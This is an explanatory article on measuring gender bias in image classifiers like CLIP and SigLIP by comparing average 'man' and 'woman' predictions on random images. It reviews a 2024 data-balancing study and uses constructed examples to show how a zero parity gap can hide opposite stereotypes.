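# Measuring gender bias in image classifiers by comparing average "man" and "woman" predictions on random images

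## How an image classifier scores the words "man" and "woman"

An image classifier given only the labels "man" and "woman" has to divide its output between them for any picture, even one with no people in it. For a photograph of an empty parked car, it might put 73% on "man" and 27% on "woman". To test for gender bias, researchers run a classifier on a random sample of pictures, most of which show no people, and compare the average scores of the two labels. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, used this test to measure what they call representation bias, roughly the distance between a model's average prediction for a group and a chosen target.

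The test is based on the idea that an empty car holds no evidence for either gender word, so a model should show indifference, meaning that it gives neither word more weight. Cars are a reasonable test case because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that CLIP, a model design OpenAI published in 2021, associates ties, cars and tools with men. It is less clear whether equal averages over thousands of pictures would show indifference, partly because of how a model computes the two scores.

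### Two encoders and a similarity

The classifiers used in this research are contrastive image-text models. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors (lists of several hundred numbers) of the same length. Training makes the vectors of matching pictures and captions more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP this way on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step the model received 32,768 pairs and had to predict which caption belonged to which picture. Nobody sorted the pictures by gender for this training, so the model learns which things go with men and which with women from the pictures and the text that people had put beside them.

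The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Even a good caption's vector does not point the same way as its picture's. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, ran eight models of the SigLIP family, a later relative of CLIP, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly non-human object classes. In every model, a flat boundary separated all the image vectors from all the text vectors. A similarity of 0.21 between a picture and the word "man" therefore means little by itself and has to be compared with the picture's similarity to other labels.

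Zero-shot classification requires only that comparison. The text encoder processes each candidate label, the image encoder processes the picture, and the label with the highest similarity to the picture is chosen. The method is called "zero-shot" because the model isn't trained on the labels in question. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. They also found that putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the bare label, and that combining 80 such templates added another 3.5%. Anyone who tests "man" against "woman" must also choose how to word the labels.

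One can freely change the list of labels. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) points out that restricting the classifier to a subset of labels takes no new training, because one keeps only the scores for those labels and compares them. This makes the gender test easy to run, but it also means that the procedure doesn't check whether the labels suit the picture.

### From similarity to probability

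To get probabilities, the classifier divides each similarity by a number T, the temperature, and then applies a function known as the softmax. Write s(man) and s(woman) for the two similarities. Then

p("man") = exp(s(man)/T) / [exp(s(man)/T) + exp(s(woman)/T)]

and p("woman") has the same form with the words exchanged. Suppose the photograph of the car has a similarity of 0.21 with "man" and 0.20 with "woman". At T = 0.01 the two quotients are 21 and 20, their exponentials stand in a ratio of about 2.72 to 1, and p("man") comes to 0.73. At T = 0.1 the quotients are 2.1 and 2.0, the ratio is about 1.11 to 1, and p("man") is only 0.52. The picture, the words and the similarities are the same in both cases. But the gap between the two probabilities is 0.46 in one and 0.05 in the other.

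Both temperatures are realistic. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier on similarities, 1/T, at 100, which keeps T at 0.01 or above. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues list an initial temperature of 10.0 in their training configuration, which makes sense if the number is the multiplier, so that T starts at 0.1. Bangachev and colleagues call the multiplier the inverse temperature and note that earlier papers on SigLIP call it the "temperature".

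Changing the temperature T can widen or narrow the gap between p("man") and p("woman") for a single picture but cannot reverse it, whereas it can reverse the average gap over several pictures. In a constructed example, one of four pictures has a similarity with "man" that is 0.05 higher than with "woman", and the other three each have a similarity with "woman" that is 0.01 higher than with "man". The average of p("man") minus p("woman") is about -0.10 at T = 0.01, a lean towards "woman", and about +0.02 at T = 0.1, a lean towards "man". At the low temperature, the first picture's gap is close to its maximum of 1, so the three smaller gaps together outweigh it. At the high temperature, all four gaps are roughly proportional to the differences in similarity. Two models with identical similarities but different temperatures can therefore have different averages, even with opposite signs.

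With two labels the formula simplifies, because only the difference between the similarities matters:

p("man") = 1 / (1 + exp(-[s(man) - s(woman)]/T))

Radford and colleagues describe the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with no bias term, meaning no constant that shifts every prediction up or down. Nothing in the classifier therefore centres the output on one half for pictures without people. If the image vectors as a group lie slightly nearer to "man" than to "woman", a photograph of gravel may also lean towards "man", largely regardless of what it shows.

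The two probabilities sum to one because the classifier compares only those two words. A p("man") of 0.73 for the car measures how well "man" matches the picture relative to "woman", not the chance that the picture contains a man. If "car" were a third option, both probabilities would probably fall close to zero. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how such models score museum collections, notes more generally that softmax scores depend on the temperature and the number of candidate prompts.

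### SigLIP and the sigmoid

SigLIP is trained to judge separately whether each image and caption belong together, rather than to choose among captions. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the softmax used in CLIP's training with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a pair is the sigmoid of t × s + b, where s is the similarity, t is the multiplier (1/T in the notation above) and b is a constant. The model learns both t, which starts at 10, and b, which starts at -10.

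With those starting values, the similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 give scores of about 0.00037 for "man" and 0.00034 for "woman". Trained values will differ, but the two scores still do not have to sum to one. Both can be low, which seems sensible for an empty car.

Most users still apply a softmax to these scores, which *BiCLIP* (2026) describes as the typical practice when classifying images with SigLIP. The constant b adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out in the softmax, and the car again gets 0.52 for "man" and 0.48 for "woman". The softmax therefore removes anything the raw scores indicated about neither word fitting the image.

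*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) shows why users apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores. It tests a procedure that adds up class probabilities to decide how many labels to list for a picture. SigLIP's raw scores do not form a probability distribution over the labels, so the running total was meaningless and the lists were so long that they were nearly useless. Sharma and Dutta therefore applied a softmax to the scores when comparing SigLIP with CLIP.

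Softmax scores sum to one, but they are not necessarily calibrated. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the label is correct, so that about 70% of the pictures that score 0.7 for a label fit it. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared several such models on recognising everyday postures and found SigLIP's scores flatter and less well calibrated than those of two models trained with a softmax. It attributes this to the lack of competition between labels in SigLIP's training. Flatter scores shrink the gap between "man" and "woman" for the same underlying bias, so a SigLIP model could look less biased than a CLIP model only because it spreads its scores more evenly.

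Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state that SigLIP "does not provide calibrated probability scores", so they changed one of their tests. To see whether a SigLIP model linked occupations to gender, they took one picture of a man and one of a woman and recorded which of the two the model matched to a word such as "nurse". This test depends only on which score is higher, and changing the temperature cannot alter that. Calibration is a more basic problem for the picture of the empty car, with CLIP as much as with SigLIP, because neither "man" nor "woman" is ever the right label and so there is no frequency of being right for the score to match.

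### Perceived gender

Even when a picture shows a person, the right label can be uncertain, because an observer has to infer gender from clothes, hair and facial features. Researchers call the result perceived gender, and it may differ from the person's own gender. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing how models match pronouns to people in pictures, defines its labels as an outside annotator's inferences and makes no claim about how the people identify. It adds that masculine and feminine presentation lie on a spectrum, and that annotators' own biases affect where they draw the line between the two.

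Annotation schemes differ in how much uncertainty they allow. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators labeled people as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown, and were told to use "unknown" when the image held too little information. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public collection of web images, used two gender categories for practical reasons. It cites evidence that a current image-reading model rarely used the label "nonbinary", and that human annotators of another dataset used it in fewer than 1% of cases. It also acknowledges that systems relying on perceived labels can misgender people.

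*REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, found that human annotators often assigned a gender even when the person in a picture was too small to identify or no face was detectable. The annotators seemed to default to male, most strongly in scenes of outdoor sports fields and parks, where "male" was 2.9 times as common as "female". They were apparently inferring gender from the surroundings, much as a model does when it scores a car as "man". If web captions contain the same habit, a contrastive model could learn it from them, although *REVISE* does not test this.

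The image of the empty car shows nobody whose gender anyone could perceive, so no annotation could confirm or correct its score for "man". The score is a fact about the model and the two words.

### Averages, associations and demographic parity

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gender bias by the statistics involved. First-order statistics are averages of a single quantity, such as how often men appear in a set of pictures or how strongly a model predicts "man" overall. Second-order statistics describe how two quantities, such as gender and occupation, go together. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *SigLIP 2* to describe how they filtered the training data for SigLIP's successor.

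A dataset can have even first-order statistics for gender and still contain a strong gender stereotype. Imagine a dataset with 100 men, of whom 80 are doctors and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are doctors and 80 are nurses. Men and women appear equally often, but a model trained on this dataset could still fully learn the stereotype that men are doctors and women are nurses.

The test on random pictures measures a first-order bias, the classifier's average lean towards one word. This average partly reflects second-order biases, which are associations between gender and particular objects. If the classifier associates cars with men, it scores "man" higher on every picture of a car, which shifts the average in proportion to the number of car pictures in the sample. An association between another object and women can offset this shift.

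Equal average gender predictions differ from demographic parity, an older and better-known fairness criterion. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the average of p("man") minus p("woman") "mean parity". Demographic parity requires a model to make a given prediction at the same average rate in each group of people. For example, a lending model satisfies it with respect to gender if it approves the same share of men as of women.

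In the lending case, gender defines the groups and the prediction is about something else, whereas in the test on random pictures, gender is the prediction and there are no groups to compare. A classifier that labels everyone in a sample of 50 men and 50 women in agreement with their perceived gender has equal average predictions for "man" and "woman". But it predicts "man" for all of the men and none of the women, which is as far from demographic parity as a model can get, even though this is the desired behavior. Demographic parity doesn't apply to a sample of empty cars, because the criterion needs people to sort into groups.

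## The 2024 study that defined the measure

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how much data balancing reduces bias in contrastive image-text models. Data balancing means dropping or reweighting training examples so that groups are equally common and unrelated to chosen labels. In balanced data, for instance, men and women appear equally often, and neither group appears with the word "nurse" more than the other. The team trained over 150 CLIP models on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same data. To see whether bias in the data carried over to the model, they needed to measure it the same way in both.

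### Bias in data and bias in models

The paper defines representation bias and association bias, each once for data and once for models. In a dataset, every example carries a list of ones and zeros that record which groups it shows. One entry might be 1 for images of perceived men and 0 for all others, and another might do the same for perceived women. Further entries could record age groups or skin tones, and an example can belong to several groups at once. The researcher chooses a target share π_k for each group k. The representation bias of the data is the largest distance between a group's target and its actual share:

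max over k of |π_k − E[s_k]|

Here s_k is the entry for group k and E is the average over the dataset. If the targets for men and women are both 50%, but 80% of the images show men and 20% show women, the representation bias is 0.3.

For a model, predictions take the place of annotations. If f_k(x) is the probability that the model assigns to group k for image x, its representation bias is

max over k of |π_k − E[f_k(x)]|

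Association bias in data is the largest difference between how often a label occurs among examples that show a group and how often it occurs among the rest. Take again the imaginary dataset of 100 men and 100 women in which 80 of the men and 20 of the women are doctors. Its representation bias is 0 and its association bias is 0.6. The version for models uses the average prediction of the label:

max over k and r of |E[f_r(x) | s_k = 1] − E[f_r(x) | s_k = 0]|

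The label r could be an occupation. One average covers the images that show group k, and the other covers the images that do not. Measuring association bias in a model therefore requires photographs of people annotated by gender. Representation bias needs no annotations, so a researcher can compute it on any set of images.

A target of one half doesn't suit every set of images. Suppose 80% of a set of photographs show men and the rest show women. A classifier that labels everyone according to their perceived gender has a representation bias of 0.3, and a classifier with a bias of zero must mislabel some of the men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues justify the target with the principle of indifference, an idea from philosophy, which they think models should follow "if images do not contain relevant evidence about subgroups". They therefore ran the test on a random subset of 8,000 images from ImageNet,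 most of which show no people.

### From representation bias to the parity gap

For the 8,000 images, the 2024 study reports the mean parity, E[p("man") − p("woman")], which differs slightly from the number in its definition. "Parity gap" is a clearer name for the mean parity, since 0 means equal averages.

The two numbers are closely related. Let m be the average of p("man"). The probabilities sum to one for each image, so the average of p("woman") is 1 − m, and

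parity gap = m − (1 − m) = 2(m − 1/2)

When both targets are one half, the averages for "man" and "woman" are each |m − 1/2| away from their target, so the representation bias is |m − 1/2|. The parity gap has twice that magnitude and also has a sign. If the model's average for "man" is 0.6, the representation bias is 0.1 and the parity gap is +0.2, while an average of 0.4 gives the same bias but a parity gap of −0.2, which indicates a lean towards "woman".

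The distance of each gender word from one half reflects the parity gap only when there are two labels and the target is one half. Suppose a classifier also has the label "car", and its average probabilities are 0.1 for "man", 0.1 for "woman" and 0.8 for "car". The parity gap is 0, but each gender word is 0.4 away from one half.

With a sample of 8,000 images, random sampling adds little error. The difference for a single image lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and the standard error of the average is at most 1/√8000, or about 0.011. The result will rarely be more than about 0.02 away from the average over all of ImageNet. Random variation in training may matter more, which is a reason to train several models with the same settings.

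In an appendix, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues repeat the analysis with the median difference instead of the mean. Changing the temperature cannot change the median's sign, an advantage they do not discuss. The temperature affects neither the direction of an image's gap nor its rank among the other images, so the same image stays in the middle and keeps its sign. In the example of four pictures whose mean gap changed sign when the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the median goes from −0.46 to −0.05, a lean towards "woman" at both temperatures. But the median does not reflect a strong lean confined to a minority of images.

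### Balancing a web dataset

The training data came from the English part of WebLI, a collection of web images paired with their alt-texts, the descriptions that websites attach to them. These pairs have no labels for gender or occupation, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used an image classifier to infer both from the picture and searched the text for matching words.

Alt-texts and image classifiers are both sometimes wrong. Many websites have poor alt-texts, and a classifier could mistake a female astronaut for a "housewife in an orange jumpsuit", an example the paper takes from earlier work. In one of the study's own examples, the text describes a male doctor falling asleep on a couch, but the classifier labelled the person as a perceived woman.

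The researchers kept the labels from images and text separate, and explained why with a made-up set of eight examples. The correlation between gender and occupation is about 0.58 in the image labels and about −0.60 in the text labels. Merging the labels, so that an attribute counts as present when either source detects it, gives a correlation of exactly zero. A dataset could therefore look balanced while the image encoder and the text encoder each learn from biased data. To prevent this, they removed the correlations between every combination of image and text labels.

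Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as the chance of keeping it. The weights should satisfy two constraints:

|E[q · (s_k − π_k)]| ≤ ε_R and |E[q · (s_k − π_k) · y_r]| ≤ ε_D

y_r is 1 if the example has label r and 0 otherwise, and ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The ε_R constraint requires each group's share of the kept examples to be close to its target. The ε_D constraint requires the same within each label, so that men and women are equally common among the doctors, the nurses and so on.

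The imaginary doctors and nurses satisfy one constraint but not the other. With a target of one half, the 100 men and 100 women already meet the constraint on overall shares. Among the doctors, however, each of the 80 men adds one half to the sum and each of the 20 women subtracts one half, so the sum is 30 instead of 0. If male doctors and female nurses get a weight of 1/4 and everyone else a weight of 1, about 20 people remain in each combination of gender and occupation, and both constraints hold.

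This would throw away 60% of the imaginary dataset, but the real one lost only about 10%, probably in part because most web images have no gender label to balance. In a trial of the algorithm, the target share was 12% for men and 12% for women, so at least 76% of the examples had neither label. Balancing in that trial reduced the strongest correlation in the data between gender and any occupation from 0.259 to 0.003.

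### Proxy objects

Removing the correlation between gender and occupations from the data may not stop a model from associating the two. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if the data contain as many female as male pilots, a model might still associate pilots with men, because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They call such linking objects proxies.

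They therefore made two balanced versions of the data. One balanced gender overall and removed correlations between gender and occupation. The other also removed correlations between gender and 42 proxies suggested by a large language model, including tools, briefcases, computers, cars, helmets and vacuums. The parity gap may depend more on proxies than on occupations, since a random picture without people can show a car or a computer but not someone at work.

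Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, reproduced the problem on a small scale. They trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They added red or blue noise to the top of each image, with the colour correlated with the answer. Balancing the data to remove this correlation worked well. On test images without the correlation, the network was 88% accurate overall and 84% accurate on the group where it did worst. They then added a green cross in one of two corners as a second misleading clue, and again balanced only colour and answer. Accuracy fell to 65% overall and 56% on the worst group.

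This also supports balancing proxies, but a list of 42 objects can't include everything associated with men or women on web pages. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that balancing an incomplete list may not reduce the bias from proxies and can even increase it.

### What narrowed the gap

The models came in two sizes, with about 30 million or 100 million parameters per encoder, and produced vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. Each training run used 1 billion image-text pairs, and the study also compares results at 100 million. For each setup, the researchers trained three models from different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and other chance elements of training. They also checked the main findings on a model that divides images into smaller patches.

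More training examples did little to shrink the parity gap. This makes sense if the gap reflects what web pages associate with men and women, because a larger sample of the same web pages contains the same associations. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) also found no improvement from much larger datasets.

Studies with other measures of bias disagree about the effect of data size. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) found that bias on photographs of faces increased in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, when its training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. But *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models and found that the size and quality of the training data were fairly consistently related to accuracy on the group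 where a model does worst. The models were trained on 24 different datasets, so the larger datasets may also have been better in other ways. Unlike the parity gap, accuracy can only be measured on images with a right answer.

Balancing the data narrowed the gap. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between matched pairs of results lean consistently in one direction. The table gives the p-values for this gap and for association bias. Each p-value is the probability of differences at least this consistent if the change in the data had no effect.

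| Comparison | Parity gap, 100 million examples | Parity gap, 1 billion | Association bias, 100 million | Association bias, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data against original data | 0.008 | 0.039 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Balanced data with proxies against original data | 0.008 | 0.008 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Balanced data with proxies against balanced data without | 0.461 | 0.742 | 0.056 | below 0.0001 |

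Both kinds of balancing did significantly better than the original data at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values show that the improvement was consistent but don't measure its size.

The evidence that proxies help is much weaker than the evidence for data balancing in general. The paper lists the benefit of proxies as its first finding, and says that they seem particularly helpful for models with long vectors and a lot of training data. But the difference between balancing with and without proxies is far from significant, with p-values of 0.461 and 0.742. Proxies could still have an effect that the test was too small to detect. The p-value of 0.008 is the lowest that this test can give for eight pairs, which suggests that it compared only a few.

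Balancing removed mostly examples with people, and an object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. Perhaps training on fewer people reduces the parity gap even if the proportions of men and women stay the same. The researchers trained models on data from which they had dropped people at random, but they used these models to explain changes in accuracy, not in the parity gap.

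### The last data a model sees

The researchers started training some models on either the original data or the version balanced with proxies, then switched them to the other after 10% or 90% of the 1 billion examples. This let them see how quickly a model picks up a bias and how quickly it loses one.

The parity gap depended heavily on the data used last, even when that data made up only 10% of the training. After a model had trained on 900 million original examples, 100 million balanced ones could greatly reduce its gap. Similarly, a short final period on the original data largely undid the effect of a long period on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on balanced data (a short extra round of training at the end) is an effective remedy for representation bias.

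Association bias, by contrast, rose or fell gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, whether those data came first or last. A model trained on 90% original data and then 10% balanced data can therefore have a small parity gap and still associate occupations with gender almost as strongly as a model trained without balanced data.

The paper doesn't explain why the parity gap changes so much faster. It may be because the model compares every image with the same two word vectors. If the vector for "man" moves slightly away from images in general, p("man") falls on all 8,000 images at once. Weakening the links between gender and many occupations may take many separate changes. If this is right, fine-tuning could lower the parity gap while leaving most of what the model has learned about men and women in place.

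### Association bias and proxies

To measure association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used three datasets with annotations of perceived gender. FairFace and UTKFace contain faces, while MIAP shows people in more ordinary scenes. For each image, the model chose between the name of an occupation and an empty string, which gave a probability for the occupation. The researchers calculated the average probability for images of men and for images of women, then took the absolute difference between the two. They averaged these differences across all occupations, although their definition of association bias uses the largest difference.

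On the original data, association bias grew with longer training, probably because the models had more time to learn the associations in the data. Balancing reduced the bias, with far lower p-values than for the parity gap. But bias was higher when balancing included proxies than when it did not, clearly so at 1 billion examples. The authors think this is because the extra constraints compete with the original ones. M4 penalizes violations of its constraints instead of strictly enforcing them, so when it cannot satisfy them all, the correlation between gender and occupations may rise as the correlation between gender and, say, briefcases falls.

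Looking only at the parity gap could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong training data. The version with proxies did at least as well on the gap as the version without them, but worse on association bias.

A further experiment used SigLIP, a larger training run of 10 billion examples and a filter that removed pairs whose text did not fit the image. The measure was the gap between how often a model picked a man and how often it picked a woman for a given occupation. Balancing with proxies reduced the largest gap from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP. The bias was clearly smaller on all three datasets but still large.

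### Whether the models still recognised gender

A model could also reach a parity gap of zero by losing the ability to tell men from women. It would then give "man" and "woman" a probability of one half each for every image, including photographs of people. It would be less useful, because it could no longer match "father" or "mother" to the right picture.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether balancing the data had narrowed the parity gap by making the models blind to gender. They had the models label the people in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP as "man" or "woman", and found no statistically significant difference between models trained on the original data, the balanced data and the balanced data with proxies (p > 0.05). Balancing had therefore not narrowed the gap in this way.

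The check suits its purpose because it uses the same two words as the parity gap and measures error with log-loss, which accounts for how confident each prediction is. A model that always gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a log-loss of 0.69, while one that always gave the correct word 0.95 would have a log-loss of 0.05. A non-significant result can't rule out a small loss of ability, but the check would probably have detected a complete loss.

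On average, balancing made the CLIP models better at classifying objects. For example, their accuracy on ImageNet after seeing ten examples of each class rose from 50.4% to 50.9% with balanced data and to 51.1% with proxies. But balancing also made them worse at matching images to captions, apparently because it removed training examples with people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of the images in COCO, one of the collections used to test caption matching. Dropping examples with people at random also improved classification and worsened caption matching.

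The SigLIP models did not have this trade-off. With balancing, their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five from 86.0% to 87.1%. These models differed from the CLIP models in design, data quality and length of training, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

### Limits stated by the authors

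Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing data is "impactful but insufficient" for making models behave fairly in use. They recommend combining it with changes to the training procedure or the finished model's output. A side experiment on a simpler problem, predicting people's income from census-type records, supports this. Balancing halved the gap between the average predictions for men and women, from 18.6 to 9.1 percentage points, while methods that changed the training or the output reduced it to about 1 point. The researchers also recommend balancing from the start of training, because fine-tuning is less effective against association bias.

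They write that fairness "cannot be reduced to statistical metrics" and say they do not discuss which groups matter or which associations are acceptable. For instance, their definitions treat any link between gender and a label as bias, whether the label is "doctor" or "beard". The study covers only contrastive models, not models that generate images or text. All of its gender labels record perceived gender, and the authors suggest repeating the work on Casual Conversations, a dataset in which people stated their own gender.

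## Four classifiers that all score zero

A model that can no longer tell men from women has a parity gap of zero, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues checked that their balanced models had not narrowed the gap this way. But a model can also have a gap of zero when it recognises men and women perfectly and links everyday objects to one gender or the other. A constructed example with four classifiers shows how.

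The sample has 1,000 images: 100 of perceived men, 100 of perceived women, 400 of tools and 400 of kitchenware. The 800 object images contain no people, so an indifferent classifier would assign 0.5 to both "man" and "woman" on each of them.

- Classifier A gives both words 0.5 on every image, including those of people.
- Classifier B gives the right word a probability of 1 for every person, and both words 0.5 for every object.
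- Classifier C is also right about every person, but gives "man" 0.9 for tools and 0.1 for kitchenware.
- Classifier D is right about every person and at first favours "man" on all objects, with 0.9 for tools and 0.7 for kitchenware. Its developers then subtract a constant from its score for "man", which brings tools to about 0.66 and kitchenware to about 0.34.

For C, p("man") minus p("woman") is +1 for each man, −1 for each woman, +0.8 for each tool and −0.8 for each piece of kitchenware. The parity gap is therefore

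(100 × 1 − 100 × 1 + 400 × 0.8 − 400 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0

The average absolute gap ignores the direction of the difference in each image, so nothing cancels:

(100 × 1 + 100 × 1 + 400 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.84

| Classifier | p("man") for tools | p("man") for kitchenware | Accuracy on people | Parity gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | chance | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
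| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0.84 |
| D before correction | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| D after correction | 0.66 | 0.34 | 100% | 0 | 0.46 |

Only B behaves as one would want, favoring neither "man" nor "woman" on images of objects and labeling people correctly. Its parity gap is the same as that of C, which has the strongest stereotypes of the four.

If a classifier predicts "man" and "woman" equally on every image that holds no evidence of gender, its average predictions for the two are also equal. But equal averages don't prove that the classifier is indifferent on each image, because differences of opposite sign can average to zero.

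### Opposite stereotypes

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can still mislead. If C gave "man" 0.2 instead of 0.1 for kitchenware, its parity gap would be only 0.08, even though its average absolute gap would be 0.76.

Stereotypes associate some objects with women and others with men. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) measured how often image generators drew women with various objects. The female share was about 77% for jewellery and similar items and about 62% for soft objects such as pillows and silk, while the objects with the most men were technical. Across all objects, the most common female share was around 40%. A classifier with the same pattern would lean modestly towards "man" on average, which would hide much stronger leans on particular objects.

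Opposite biases can also nearly cancel in language models. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and contain no words strongly linked to either gender. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Every model was neutral on fewer than half of the pairs. Yet for two models, OPT 6.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the share of pairs that leaned female minus the share that leaned male was about −3 percentage points on the set with the longest sentences. On the set with the shortest sentences, the difference was about −51 points for both models, so the near-balance also depended on the choice of sentences.

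*Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) found that a language model with little overall gender preference can still stereotype strongly. The study had models fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. It measured skew, a general preference for one gender's pronouns, separately from stereotype, a tendency to match pronouns to the gender usually associated with the occupation. Both are differences between accuracy scores on a scale of 0 to 100. RoBERTa had a skew of 9.2 and a stereotype score of 32.8, while DistilBERT, which chose male pronouns almost regardless of occupation, had 61.2 and 1.3. Of the six models tested without modification, RoBERTa had the least skew and the most stereotype. The parity gap resembles skew, and ranking these models by skew alone would have ranked the most stereotyped model as the least biased.

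Research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, makes the same distinction. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) calls a bias score skew-sensitive if it detects when neutral words are closer on average to one group, and stereotype-sensitive if it detects when different words lean towards different groups. It proves that a score needs both properties for its "no bias" value to be trustworthy. *The SAME score* (2022) considers a word list that combines two sets with different stereotypes, much like the tools and kitchenware here. The parity gap is skew-sensitive but not stereotype-sensitive.

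Replacing the mean with the median, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do in their appendix, doesn't help. C scores "man" higher on half of its images and "woman" higher on the other half, so the median difference is also zero. The median is also sensitive to individual images. Swapping one picture of kitchenware for one of a tool would move C's median to +0.8, while the mean would rise by less than 0.002.

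### Removing the gap with one constant

D shows that developers can bring the parity gap to zero without changing what a model has learned about any object. The correction acts on the logit, the number that enters the softmax, which is the similarity divided by the temperature. Before the correction, the "man" logit exceeds the "woman" logit by

ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for tools and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for kitchenware

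The midpoint is about 1.52. Subtracting it from the "man" logit leaves about +0.675 for tools and −0.675 for kitchenware, which correspond to probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. The scores for people stay the same because D gives them probabilities of 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.01, this correction is equivalent to lowering every image's similarity with "man" by 0.0152.

A constant like this exists for any real classifier. As the constant added to the "man" logit goes from very negative to very positive, the average of p("man") rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, so some constant makes the average exactly one half.

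The corrected D still ranks every tool above every piece of kitchenware for "man", since subtracting the same number from all the logits does not change their order. The correction even increases the difference in p("man") between the two kinds of object, from 0.20 to about 0.33, because a given difference in logits has the most effect on probabilities near one half.

The constant can also do harm if the model is less certain about people than D is. Subtracting 1.52 turns any p("man") below about 0.82 into one below 0.5. For example, a perceived man whom the model had correctly labelled with p("man") = 0.7 would now be labelled "woman".

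de Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried a related correction on their language models. They divided the probability of each pronoun by its probability in the same sentence with the occupations hidden, which amounts to subtracting a number from each logit, though a different one for each sentence. This was meant to reduce skew. In the six unmodified models, skew fell in three and rose in three. RoBERTa went from a slight lean towards female pronouns to a strong lean towards male ones, and its skew rose from 9.2 to 46.6. D's correction works perfectly only because its developers chose the constant on the same images that they used for the test.

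Training might accidentally produce something like the corrected D. If fine-tuning on balanced data narrows the parity gap mainly by moving the vector for "man" away from images in general, the ranking of objects would stay mostly the same. A simple test would be to compare the gaps for different objects before and after fine-tuning.

### Figures that separate the classifiers

Accuracy on people separates A from the other three classifiers, and it is the only measure on which B does better than A. A and B have identical gaps on objects, and A has the lower average absolute gap only because it fails to recognise anyone.

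The gap by object class separates B from C and D. For tools and kitchenware respectively, the gaps are 0 and 0 in B, +0.8 and −0.8 in C, and about +0.33 and −0.33 in the corrected D. C and D have the same stereotypes, but they are stronger in C, where the average absolute gap is 0.84, compared with 0.46 in D.

It makes sense to calculate the average absolute gap only on images without people, so that a model gets no penalty for recognising men and women. The four values then become 0, 0, 0.80 and about 0.33. This figure has two weaknesses of its own:

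- It depends on the temperature. Doubling C's temperature would reduce its value on objects from 0.80 to 0.50, although its similarities would be the same.
- It does not distinguish opposite stereotypes from a general lean. A classifier that gave "man" 0.9 for every object would also have a value of 0.80.

Under the rule that Belem and colleagues used for sentences, 100% of object images would be neutral for A and B, and 0% for C and D. The share of neutral images therefore separates the indifferent classifiers from the others, but it depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.65 to 2 would make the corrected D count as neutral on every object.

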